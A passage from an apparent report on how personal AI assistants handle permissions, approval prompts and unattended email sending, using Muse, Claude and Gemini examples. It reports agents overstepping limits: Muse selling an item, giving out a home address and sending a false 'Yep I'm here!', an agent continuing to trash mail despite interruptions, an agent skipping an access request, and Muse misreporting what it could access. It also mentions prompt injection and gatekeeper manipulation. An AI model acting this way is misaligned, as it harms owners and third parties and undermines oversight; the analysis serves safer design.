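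These descriptions come from the companies that sell the products. Sheasha acknowledges that when Meta's staff let Muse run unattended in their own inboxes and calendars before the launch, it "didn't always work out as planned". He expects Muse to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less harmful ones. Meta evidently doesn't consider prompt injection a solved problem, since it offers up to $130,000 for a successful attack that affects a single user.

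The system around the gatekeeper can also have security flaws. Less than three weeks after the launch, The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, with its emails and files. Such an attacker might not need to get anything past Sentinel. Meta initially gave the flaw the third-highest of five severity levels. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that Meta patched another flaw revealed that month.

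A gatekeeper that uses a language model can also misread an action or be manipulated by an attack. Its task is easier than the assistant's because it judges only one proposed action, but the proposal may contain the attacker's text.

#### Inside the agent's program or at each service

Sentinel controls what leaves the machine, but rules can also be enforced inside the agent's own program. HackerNoon's *Authorization Belongs Inside the OpenClaw Agent Loop (Not at the Edge)* demonstrates this with OpenClaw and Cedar, a language for writing access rules. The modified OpenClaw checks every tool call against the rules before running it. If it refuses a call, it returns the reason to the agent and may suggest what would be allowed. An agent that can't send an email can then save a draft instead of giving up.

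The explanation could also help the agent find a way around the rule. The test agent that skipped its access request was "being helpful" in this way. Refusals are safer if every other way of taking the action goes through the same check, but this is hard to guarantee inside a program that can run commands.

Michael Schwartz, who runs the identity software company Gluu, wants each service to have its own policy check. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* summarises a talk in which he argues that a single gateway leaves everything behind it trusted. His main concern is companies, but the argument also applies to personal accounts. If Google offered a real draft-only scope, owners wouldn't need to rely on every assistant's maker to build one. The drawback is that each service would produce its own log of decisions, and someone would have to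 read them.

### Predicting what an owner would allow

Someone has to write the gatekeeper's rules, and few owners want to decide on hundreds of permissions. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) proposes predicting an owner's decisions from details such as their age, experience with AI and concern about privacy. The assistant could then ask the owner to approve a batch of likely permissions at once.

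Their system, PATH, arranges permissions in a hierarchy. Placing an order, for example, requires permission to fill the shopping cart and permission to use the credit card. For each permission, PATH estimates the probability *q* that the user would grant it if she had already granted everything it depends on. It then calculates the overall probability *p* by multiplying:

*p*(permission) = *q*(permission) × the *p* of each permission directly above it

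Suppose the probability of allowing an assistant to read mail is 0.9. If *q* is 0.8 for drafting and 0.5 for sending, the overall probabilities are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for drafting and 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36 for sending. With a cut-off of 0.5, PATH would predict that the person allows drafting but not sending. A permission can never score higher than one it depends on, so PATH never predicts that someone would allow sending but not reading.

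Multiplying can give an overly cautious score when two branches share a source. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner connects her mail, and if she does, she will certainly allow both reading and drafting. A third permission that depends on both, and that she would then certainly grant, should score 0.5. PATH's formula gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 because it counts the decision to connect her mail twice.

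Cui and colleagues tested PATH on three kinds of data. The hierarchies included email and file operations, as well as payments, health and smart-home controls. In the table, AUC is the chance that PATH scores a permission the person granted above one they didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of predicted permissions that were right with the share of granted permissions that PATH found, with a maximum of 1.

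| Data | People in the test | Permissions | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, separate decisions | 400 | 171 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Simulated, related decisions | 400 | 171 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Profiles and answers invented by ChatGPT | 50 | 167 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Answers from real people | 51 | 447 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The results are weakest for real people. If the F1 score of 0.41 pools all the decisions, PATH made about three mistakes for every permission it correctly predicted. A mistake is either predicting permission to share something automatically when the person hadn't given it, or missing permission they had given. F1 weights both errors equally, although wrongly sharing a medical record is much worse than asking an unnecessary question. An older method also ranked the real answers as well as PATH did.

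PATH had no hierarchy violations, whereas predicting each permission separately broke the hierarchy in 11% of predictions on real data. This shows only that PATH's answers are consistent, since a system that allowed everything would also have no violations.

The real answers were also about sharing data, so they are weak evidence of whether people would let an assistant send or delete anything. And PATH predicts what someone would agree to, which may be far more than a task needs. For example, an owner might be willing to give an assistant access to her whole Drive, but she gains nothing by doing so if it only sorts newsletters.

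### Expiry, revocation and logs

A permission may become unnecessary after a few months. Axios reports that Muse users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. According to Meta, users must approve every purchase but can choose how long permissions for other tasks last.

The strictest version is a permission that works once. In the Biometric Update article's example, an employee asks for access to a dashboard, sees exactly what the assistant will submit and confirms it. The system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one action the assistant may take. The permission expires if unused, and a changed request needs a new confirmation. If the connection fails and the assistant tries again, the system detects the repeat and doesn't create a second request. The same method would prevent duplicate emails when an assistant retries a send that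 may already have gone through. For riskier actions, the article recommends a confirmation the assistant can't produce, such as a fingerprint check.

Permissions that expire after each task suit occasional jobs best. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people use agents largely for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. An owner who had to renew access each morning would soon develop approval fatigue and look for a standing permission. A reasonable compromise is to keep a standing permission for reading and labelling but let the permission to send expire. Nylas advises developers to request permission to send only when the user first clicks "send". With Gmail, though, a program that holds gmail.modify for labelling can already send.

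Users should revoke access in the account's settings rather than by messaging the assistant. Disconnecting a service stops new access but doesn't remove what the assistant has already learned. Help Net Security reports that Duet keeps this information in its memory until the user resets it. Apps connected to Claude also carry over to Duet, so someone who connected Gmail to ask a few questions in a chat may also have given an always-on agent access.

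Some services refuse agents altogether. Axios reports that the restaurant booking company Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that platforms should have to admit agents that meet certain standards, including explicit authorisation from the user, revocable access and records that others can check. Their argument rests on an economic model and simulations, so it doesn't show how such a scheme would work in practice.

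The owner can use a log to find what needs repair after a bad action, though a log can't prevent one. It should record the owner's request, the exact action, any approval, the result, and whether the owner or the assistant acted, since an email in the sent folder may look the same either way. Meta says Muse keeps a full record of its actions, its plans and every permission the user has approved.

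An agent shouldn't write the only log of its actions. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, one practitioner suggests having agents save their output to a text file as they work. That helps with troubleshooting, but if an agent misinterprets what it did, its log will be wrong too. Meta's advice to ask Muse what it can access has the same weakness. Muse told Jason Aten that it couldn't access his chat history, but it was syncing his Messages database at the time.

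### A permission set for sorting mail and proposing replies

Suppose Nora, the furniture maker, wants an assistant that sorts her mail and proposes replies. It has to search and read messages, change their labels or folders, and create drafts. It doesn't need her calendar, her Drive or any power to send. The smallest set that covers this work looks different in the two mail services:

| | Gmail | Outlook |
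|---|---|---|
| Account permission | gmail.modify | Mail.ReadWrite, without Mail.Send |
| Tools to allow | Search, read, add and remove labels, create drafts | Search, read, move, create drafts |
| Tools to block | Send, reply, forward, trash, mark as spam, create filters, delete labels | Send, reply, forward, delete |
| What stops it from sending | The connector | Microsoft's servers |
| What stops permanent deletion | Google's servers | The connector |

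Nora probably can't choose the account permission, because the assistant's maker decides what to request. She can compare the consent screen with the table and look for another product if the screen lists much more access than the table does. But she can usually choose which tools the assistant may use. In Claude's Gmail connector, she should block the two "sensitive" label tools but leave the ordinary label-removing tool on, because the list has no separate tool for archiving.

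If Nora wants Google itself to prevent sending, she needs an assistant that works with only the gmail.readonly permission. It can suggest replies and list newsletters to archive, but she has to copy the replies and archive the newsletters herself. That is a lot of work for forty emails a day, but reasonable for an account that holds her medical and legal correspondence.

None of this helps if the assistant can also open Gmail in a browser where Nora is signed in. Some agents have a "logged out" mode, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a way to act without the user's credentials. Nora could use that mode to look up timber prices and keep the assistant out of her own browser.

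Before relying on these settings, she should test them by asking the assistant to send a message to her own address rather than a customer's. If it replies that it isn't allowed to, she should tell it to try anyway, because a refusal shows only how the model behaves. In Outlook, the attempt should end in an error from Microsoft. In Gmail, the connector should have no sending tool. If the message arrives, one of the settings is wrong.

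## Do people read what they approve?

When a gatekeeper can't settle whether to allow an action, it asks the owner. Claude's Manual mode asks her about most actions anyway. The products differ a lot in what they ask about:

| Assistant | Asks before | Goes ahead without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Sending messages, changing the owner's data, buying things, submitting web forms, signing in with a Google account, starting a browser task, editing shared documents | Bulk changes to private to-do items in Google Tasks |
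| Claude's Google connectors, Manual mode | Sending, replying and forwarding; sharing, moving and trashing Drive files; other actions on the owner's behalf | Searching and reading, and any action the owner has set to "Always allow" |
| Claude's Google connectors, Auto mode | Actions that an automated check flags, and tools set to "Always ask" | The rest, including sending email and sharing files |
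| Muse | Purchases and other sensitive actions, such as sending email | Lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised |
| OpenAI's dots, during research they start themselves | Nothing, because the research tools can't send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser | Reading connected sources and saving private notes |

The rows for Spark and Claude follow Google's and Anthropic's help pages. The Muse row relies on press accounts of its launch, which differ slightly on email. Mint reports that Muse requires permission to send an email, while TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports only that sending "can require explicit approval". The last row doesn't cover tasks the owner gives a dot. For those, Tom's Guide advises the owner to add a rule that the dot must ask before it deletes files.

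Suppose an owner wants a reply sent to her accountant and an invoice moved to another Drive folder. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Auto mode, it asks about neither unless the check flags something. Spark should ask about the reply, and about the move if Google counts that as changing her data. Google's wording is somewhat ambiguous, since it says Spark is "designed to" ask and makes an exception for to-do items, even though adding or editing those also changes her data.

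### Approving 93 requests in 100

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. If most of the requests were sound, users who read every prompt would also have approved most of them, so the high rate doesn't show that people were approving without reading.

Suppose that 7 in every 100 requests are bad. A programmer who reads everything and refuses exactly those seven approves 93%. A colleague who reads nothing and refuses seven at random also approves 93%, but on average he catches only about one bad request in fourteen. More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad requests the user refuses, and *f* the share of good requests she refuses by mistake. Then:

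approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *d*)

Anthropic's 93% is the left side of this equation. An owner deciding whether to rely on approval prompts needs to know *d*, which she can't work out from the approval rate alone.

Anthropic also says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. That is plausible, but one average can't show a decline in attention. Falling reading times or a growing number of bad requests approved would be better evidence. Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its prompts, but that isn't conclusive either. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, while a single command gives her less to disagree with.

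Anthropic first tried asking users for permission less often. It put Claude Code in a restricted workspace, where the agent can read files and write inside the project folder but has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. A dangerous request that used to appear among 99 others would now appear among 15, if it still triggered a prompt. That should make it easier to spot, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch.

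A mail assistant can copy part of this design. It can label messages, write drafts and archive newsletters without asking, provided it keeps a log, because the owner can reverse all of these actions. It still has to ask before sending, because the owner can't reverse an email once it has gone to someone else. For an owner who answers thirty emails a day through her assistant, sending probably accounts for most of the prompts, so the reduction in prompts would be much smaller than 84%.

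Experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This looks more like a different way of supervising than like carelessness, since they let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. That can work for a long coding task, where a mistake may do no harm for several minutes. An email agent may finish a harmful action before the user can interrupt it. Interrupting can also fail, as it did when Summer Yue interrupted her agent three times in three minutes and it kept going. Anthropic warns that this kind of supervision takes technical knowledge and attention, and that it gets harder when several agents work together.

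The later remedy was Auto mode, which in Claude Code catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls "overeager behaviors" before they happen. Whether an owner should prefer this automated check to her own judgement depends on how many she would have caught herself (*d*).

All these numbers describe programmers, and they come from a company that was replacing prompts with something else. Anthropic doesn't expect other office workers to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. It concluded that Claude Cowork needed fixed limits instead of a user who can grant exceptions. An email is easier to understand than a command, but Nora could understand every word of her draft and still miss that €1,580 was last year's price.

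### Experiments on checking and warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

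A more accurate assistant may make its owner a worse checker. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find target objects in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The owner of a good assistant is in a similar position to people searching for rare targets, because nearly everything she checks is fine, though the percentages won't carry over from searching pictures to reading emails.

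*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screen that listed what a phone app would be allowed to do. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it when installing an app, and 3% of the people surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The screen appeared for both harmless and harmful apps, so users had little reason to pay attention to it.

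Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million of them. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing, and Chrome users past about a quarter. For warnings about a website's security certificate, which are often false alarms, the shares were higher, at a third for Firefox and 70.2% for Chrome. The gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters, although their users may also have differed.

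He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied something closer to a personal assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute*. Their 248 participants supervised a language-model agent through six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied whether participants could intervene at each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But users too easily trusted plans that looked plausible. Nora's draft presents the same kind of problem, because all three of its mistakes look reasonable.

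The study measured trust and the results of whole tasks, but not how often people catch a wrong address in an approval prompt. A researcher could measure this by showing people a hundred proposed actions, five of them deliberately bad, and counting how many of the bad ones they refuse. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. An assistant's maker could run the same test on its own users, with their consent, using planted actions that do nothing when approved.

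### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a Logitech keyboard. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse agreed to a deal on its own and gave the buyer Robb's home address for the pickup.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account, and only then told Robb what had happened.

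Reports differ on the price. Mint reported that Muse accepted a $600 offer for the keyboard, but Robb's screenshots show a listing at CA$15. He also complained that Muse had agreed to a "lowball price", and $600 would be far above that listing. The $600 offer may have been for something else Robb was selling, though this is a guess. For another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his stated minimum, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error.

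Meta's first response to the address complaint was less accommodating. David Singleton of the Muse team said he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar cases Muse had "correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this, saying Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

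Robb and Meta then went through the records together. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the records showed that Muse had offered Robb a choice between one-time and standing permission to message buyers, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". Muse's messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy controls, and it promised to make the prompt clearer.

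Both accounts can be true. On Marketplace, sellers answer questions, accept prices and give out addresses by sending messages, so permission to send messages technically covered everything Muse did. Robb thought of accepting an offer as a separate decision, as most sellers would. He may have read the whole prompt and still misjudged what he was allowing, because it stated the operation but not its possible consequences.

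The case also shows why counting prompts can mislead. A company's statistics would record one approval from Robb, but that approval let through a price, an address and a false statement that he was at home.

Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without asking, and Muse promised to follow the rule. That promise may be no more reliable than the rule Yue's agent saved to its memory after her accident. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which was more effective.

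### What a prompt should show

An assistant has to ask for approval before it acts. Three flaws reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a programmer opened a folder from a stranger, and Claude Code ran a command from the folder's settings before asking "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code ignore such settings until the user has answered. Robb's question also came too late, because the buyer was already outside.

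Here is how three vague requests could become informative ones:

| Vague request | Informative request |
|---|---|
| Allow the assistant to send an email? | Send to Anna Berger, architect, who isn't in this thread? The message quotes a price of €1,580 and includes two emails from your timber supplier. You can't take it back. |
| Allow changes to your mailbox? | Put 9,412 messages from 310 senders in the trash? You can restore them for 30 days. |
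| Always allow messages to buyers? | Answer questions about the keyboard until it is sold? The assistant will ask again before it accepts a price or gives out your address. |

The program should take these details from the proposed action itself, not from the model's description of it. A model that has confused Anna Berger with Anna Berg would describe the email as going to the customer. This is partly why Sentinel has a separate approval channel.

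#### The recipient

Owners may not read the name they are shown, even if it is the right one. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues made people dismiss the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields. With an ordinary pop-up, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after few. More people responded when the design kept them from closing the pop-up immediately. Only the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed field eliminated the effect of repetition.

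For an email, the equivalent would be to make the owner choose the recipient, for example by tapping "Anna Berg, customer" or "Anna Berger, architect". Doing this for every message would be maddening. It makes more sense when the address is new to the conversation, which is also when the model is most likely to have picked the wrong person. The experiment used an artificial dialog with no real email at stake, so it supports the method but doesn't show how many misdirected emails it would prevent.

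#### The full text

The approval prompt should show the whole message, including attachments and the quoted thread that Gmail would hide, because owners can't catch a mistake in something they aren't shown.

But people are likely to skim a long prompt, and the trust they placed in plausible plans suggests that more plausible text won't make them more suspicious. Highlighting the figures, dates and addresses and noting where each came from should help. For example, "€1,580, from your quotation of March last year" would show Nora that the price might be out of date, which "€1,580" alone wouldn't. Neither *Plan-Then-Execute* nor the warning studies tested this, so it is still a sensible guess.

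#### The number of items

Showing how many messages a command will affect helps people catch mistakes of scale. Someone reading the command that Yue's agent used to trash her old mail would have to know her mailbox well to guess whether it covered forty messages or four thousand. Her accident doesn't show whether a count would have stopped her, because she never got a prompt, but trashing 4,000 messages is hard to mistake for a small cleanup. The owner also needs a list of senders, because a count of 28 "newsletters" looks normal even if one of them is the electricity bill.

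#### What can't be undone

Makers could mark irreversible actions fairly reliably, since Sufi's review mostly matched the draft ratings for that class. But sending any email is irreversible, and if every "thanks, see you Thursday" comes with a red warning, the owner will soon ignore the warnings, much as Android users ignored the permissions screen. The browser studies suggest saving strong warnings for cases that are both rare and serious. An assistant could state in plain text that an email can't be recalled, and show the red warning only when the message goes to a new address, contains a home address or bank details, or agrees to a price.

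#### One review for many items

Asking about 28 newsletters one at a time would teach the owner to press "Allow" without reading. A single list showing each sender beside a checkbox takes less effort and makes an odd item easier to spot, because the others are alike. Replies to twelve different people don't suit batch approval, because each has its own recipient, facts and promises, and an "Approve all" button would hide those differences. Even for similar items, the evidence for batch approval is incomplete, because no real users reviewed the lists of changes in the YoloFS tests.

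A user who chooses "Allow Always" approves actions that don't exist yet, unlike one who approves a list of items together. Robb couldn't inspect the conversation with the buyer when he gave his permission, because it hadn't happened. A standing permission therefore needs limits that a list doesn't, such as an expiry date and a statement of what the assistant will still ask about. If Robb's prompt had defaulted to the narrowest permission Muse offers, he would have had to widen it deliberately.

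Only the owner sees an approval prompt, so even with a perfect one, the recipient may not know that software wrote the message. The buyer outside Robb's building believed a person had written "Yep I'm here!" Robb suggested labelling such messages "Sent By Muse", so that buyers would at least know software had written them.

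## What do the principles cost in usefulness, and when should they be relaxed?

If Muse had only drafted its messages, Matt Robb would have had to deal with every keyboard buyer himself, which was the work he wanted to hand over. Strict limits on where data can go also make an assistant fail at some tasks, as they do with CaMeL, and keeping the model on the owner's device usually means using a weaker one. Archiving has few drawbacks beyond using storage and cluttering search results. Drafting takes some of the owner's time for every message and delays every reply, so it is probably the principle owners most want to relax.

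### What drafting already saves

The largest field experiment on AI help with email tested a tool that wrote drafts for people to send. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. In Outlook, it could summarise threads, flag messages that needed a response, answer questions about the inbox and draft replies.

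Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average, even though one in ten workers with access never used it. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%. They based this estimate on the random assignment because comparing regular users with everyone else would also have picked up other differences between the groups. Regular users also spent about 50 minutes less per week on email outside working hours.

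Some of the 3.6 hours may come from rearranging work rather than doing it faster. The researchers counted a gap of less than 15 minutes between two emails as email time. A worker who answers all her email at noon, instead of checking it while she writes a report, would therefore seem to save time even if each email took as long as before. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions, and they gained almost four hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour, which is valuable in itself.

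The experiment has other limits. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers. The firms had volunteered to be early adopters, and the tool is now old. The researchers couldn't read any of the emails, so they don't know whether the replies got better or worse.

Regular Copilot users replied in about 14 email threads a week, roughly as many as they would have without it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, describes their replies as somewhat faster. But Dillon and colleagues found a difference of only about half an hour, when the average reply had taken more than 16 hours, and that difference could be due to chance.

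### What only unattended sending could save

Suppose each of those 14 threads needs one reply, and a worker takes 20 seconds to check each draft. Checking would take her less than five minutes a week. If the assistant sent every reply without her review, she would save that time on top of the 3.6 hours she may already have saved. Someone who sends thirty replies a day would save ten minutes a day, which is more noticeable but still modest.

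Letting the assistant send email unattended would shorten the 16 hours much more than drafting would. A draft has to wait until the user returns to her inbox, whereas an assistant that is allowed to send can reply within a minute.

Two newer papers come closer to this, with experiments in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on an experiment with 5,940 fairly new employees over four weeks in early 2024, in which the treated group saw suggested replies in an extra box. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), 302 of 647 workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while still answering the other chats themselves. These designs separate suggesting a reply from handling a conversation. But a trained person was on duty in both experiments, so they can't show what happens when an assistant writes to people while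 its owner is asleep.

### The case for letting it send

A customer emails Nora and two other furniture makers at nine in the evening, asking to see a bookcase on Saturday. Nora's assistant can see that she is free at ten that day and could offer the time immediately. If it only saves a draft, Nora won't see it until eight the next morning, and by then the customer may have made an appointment with another maker.

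Delays also add up when a job has several steps. Suppose the assistant has to ask a supplier for a delivery date, offer that date to a customer and then book a van. If Nora checks drafts once a day, the job takes at least three days, even if everyone else answers immediately. An assistant that is allowed to send messages itself could finish the job overnight.

Some people can't review every message. Someone recovering from an operation may not be able to look at a screen for long, and someone whose disability makes reading slow may need several minutes for each draft. If the assistant can't reply without their review, often no reply will be sent. In *Intelligent Software* (1995), the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had. An executive with a good secretary doesn't read every letter before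 it goes out, so an assistant that makes its owner read everything gives her much less help than such a secretary would.

Constant questions can also cancel out the benefit. *Interface agents*, a 2002 review, warns that an assistant that keeps interrupting with irrelevant information would increase its user's workload.

### The case for making it wait

In the Copilot experiment, people saved hours using a tool that left sending to them. An owner who insists on drafts keeps that benefit and avoids sending something she can't take back. She gives up only the extra speed of automatic sending, and nobody has measured how much that speed is worth in a personal inbox.

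Speed also lets mistakes spread. If the assistant misreads Nora's opening hours, it can send the wrong ones to forty customers before breakfast. In the overnight job, if the assistant gets a delivery date wrong in the first step, it promises the customer that date in the second and schedules a van for it in the third. A daily check of the drafts would probably stop the error at the first step.

Nora's experiment can also harm people who didn't agree to take part in it, such as a customer who drives an hour to a locked showroom or a client whose private details end up in the wrong email. Owners tend to overlook this harm when they decide how much checking is worth their time.

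The comparison with a secretary is weaker than it sounds, because a secretary knows which letters are delicate and brings those to her employer, and a stranger can't take control of her by hiding an instruction in white text. People who can't review drafts have the most to gain from an assistant that works unattended, but they are also the most exposed to its errors because they are less able to notice a bad email afterwards and repair the damage.

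These objections are much stronger for some messages than for others. The offer of Saturday at ten is short, it answers a direct question, and the worst likely result is an awkward phone call. A mistake in a quotation for a fitted library could do more harm. It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each kind of message whether the assistant may send it.

### When checking is worth the time

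For one kind of message, let *e* be the share of replies with an error, *d* the share of those errors that the owner catches when she checks, *H* the average harm of an error that gets through, in minutes of her time, and *c* the minutes it takes to check one reply. On average, each reply then costs her:

- *eH* if the assistant sends it unreviewed
- *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*H* if she reviews it, because she spends the time and still misses some errors

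Reviewing is cheaper when *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*H* is less than *eH*. Subtracting the errors she misses from both sides leaves a simple rule:

review pays when *e* × *d* × *H* > *c*

In a hypothetical batch of 100 replies, the owner spends 20 seconds checking each one, or 33 minutes in total. She catches 70% of the errors and loses an hour to each one she misses.

| Error rate | Cost if sent unreviewed | Cost if reviewed |
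|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 errors × 60 = 120 minutes | 33 + 0.6 missed errors × 60 = 69 minutes |
| 0.5% | 0.5 errors × 60 = 30 minutes | 33 + 0.15 missed errors × 60 = 42 minutes |

Checking is worth her time only if the error rate *e* is above *c*/(*dH*), which is ⅓ ÷ 42, or about 0.8%.

All of these inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them. People find fewer errors when errors are rare, so a very good assistant may also reduce *d*. If the owner catches only 35% of errors, the break-even rate doubles to about 1.6%. If she catches the original 70% but each reply loses an average of a minute's worth of value while waiting for her, each check effectively takes 80 seconds, and the break-even rate is about 3.2%. For someone who needs three minutes to read a draft, it is about 7%, without counting any loss from waiting.

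A rare disaster can make checking worthwhile again, even though the assistant makes hardly any more mistakes. Nora might promise a whole kitchen at half its price, for example. If, in addition to the ordinary errors, one reply in 10,000 loses the owner 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, the expected loss rises by 100 minutes per 100 replies. At the ordinary error rate of 0.5%, the owner then loses 130 minutes per 100 replies by sending them unreviewed, and 33 + 9 + 30 = 72 minutes by reviewing them.

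That result assumes that the owner catches 70% of the disasters too. If a disastrous email looks as ordinary as Nora's offer of €1,580 did, she might catch only 10%. She then loses 132 minutes with reviewing, which is no better than not looking. For harm that is large and hard to spot, she needs a limit that makes such an email impossible, such as a rule that the assistant never quotes a price by itself.

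She can also check only some of the replies. Suppose 20 of the 100 contain a price, an attachment or a new address, and those 20 account for 80% of the ordinary harm. At the 0.5% error rate, checking just these takes 7 minutes and leaves 13 minutes of harm. The total is 20 minutes, compared with 42 for checking everything and 30 for checking nothing.

The rule doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker would aim for whichever kind of message the owner has stopped checking.

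### Two early designs

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes's group at MIT built an email agent that learned from its user's behaviour. According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on Maes's 1994 article about the work, it learned to prioritise, delete, forward, sort and archive messages. Fleming and Cohen, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, a paper from 1998, describe how the MIT agents decided what to do:

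1. The agent compares a new message with past ones, giving more weight to features that have predicted the user's actions well, such as the sender.
2. It chooses an action based on what the user did in the most similar cases and calculates how confident it is.
3. If its confidence reaches the "do-it" threshold, it acts and adds the action to a list that the user can look through later.
4. If its confidence reaches only the lower "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action.
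5. If it falls short of both, it consults other agents, and does nothing if that doesn't help.

The user sets both thresholds, which *Software Agents* describes in a 1993 system by Maes and Robyn Kozierok. A cautious user could start with a do-it threshold so high that the agent only made suggestions, then lower it as the suggestions proved right. According to Elon University, Maes expected people to build trust gradually, as they would with a new human assistant.

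Fleming and Cohen found a weakness in how the agents handled ambiguous messages. In their example, the user files mail from David in one folder and mail about the hockey pool in another, and then David writes about the hockey pool. The two folders get nearly equal scores, 2.272 and 2.201. The MIT agent would have very low confidence and probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that it hadn't acted. Fleming and Cohen proposed that the agent ask the user, but only if the question's value exceeded a "bother threshold" she had set. Less pressing questions would collect in a "question box" until she had time. An assistant unsure which Anna its owner meant could use the same method.

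The bigger weakness is that confidence measures only how likely the agent is to be right. The agent might be equally confident about filing David's message and forwarding it, but putting it in the wrong folder is easy to fix, unlike sending it to a stranger. Setting a separate threshold for each action helps, but the user has to work out how high each one should be.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research included the cost of a mistake in the decision. His LookOut (1999) helped people schedule meetings from their email. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explains that when the user opened a message, a program estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could then act, by opening the calendar and filling in an appointment, or it could ask her, or do nothing.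 The value of acting was:

value(act) = *p* × value(act, if she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × value(act, if she doesn't)

The values of asking and doing nothing have the same form, and LookOut chose the option with the highest. These invented values show how it works:

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Asking is never the best option when the user's wishes are certain, but it is never very bad either. Acting and asking have equal value when 0.2 + 0.8*p* = 0.8 + 0.1*p*, so *p* is about 0.86. Asking and doing nothing have equal value when *p* is about 0.29. LookOut would do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 86%, and act above 86%. If the user were concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window would annoy her more, and the threshold for acting would rise.

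LookOut's "act" was closer to drafting than to sending, because the user could still edit the appointment before saving it. Suppose the unwanted action is an email already sent to a client, with a value of −5 instead of 0.2. With the rest of the table unchanged, the assistant would have to be more than 98% sure before acting. A language model's stated confidence of 98% isn't enough, because the model may be wrong more than 2% of the time at that stated confidence.

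Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program was uncertain. If LookOut couldn't determine which hour a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, when a customer asks for a price, Nora's assistant could reply that Nora will send a quotation tomorrow. The customer gets a quick answer, and the reply commits Nora to very little.

More recent work still uses levels like these. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents' memory for how their users like to work with them, defines three:

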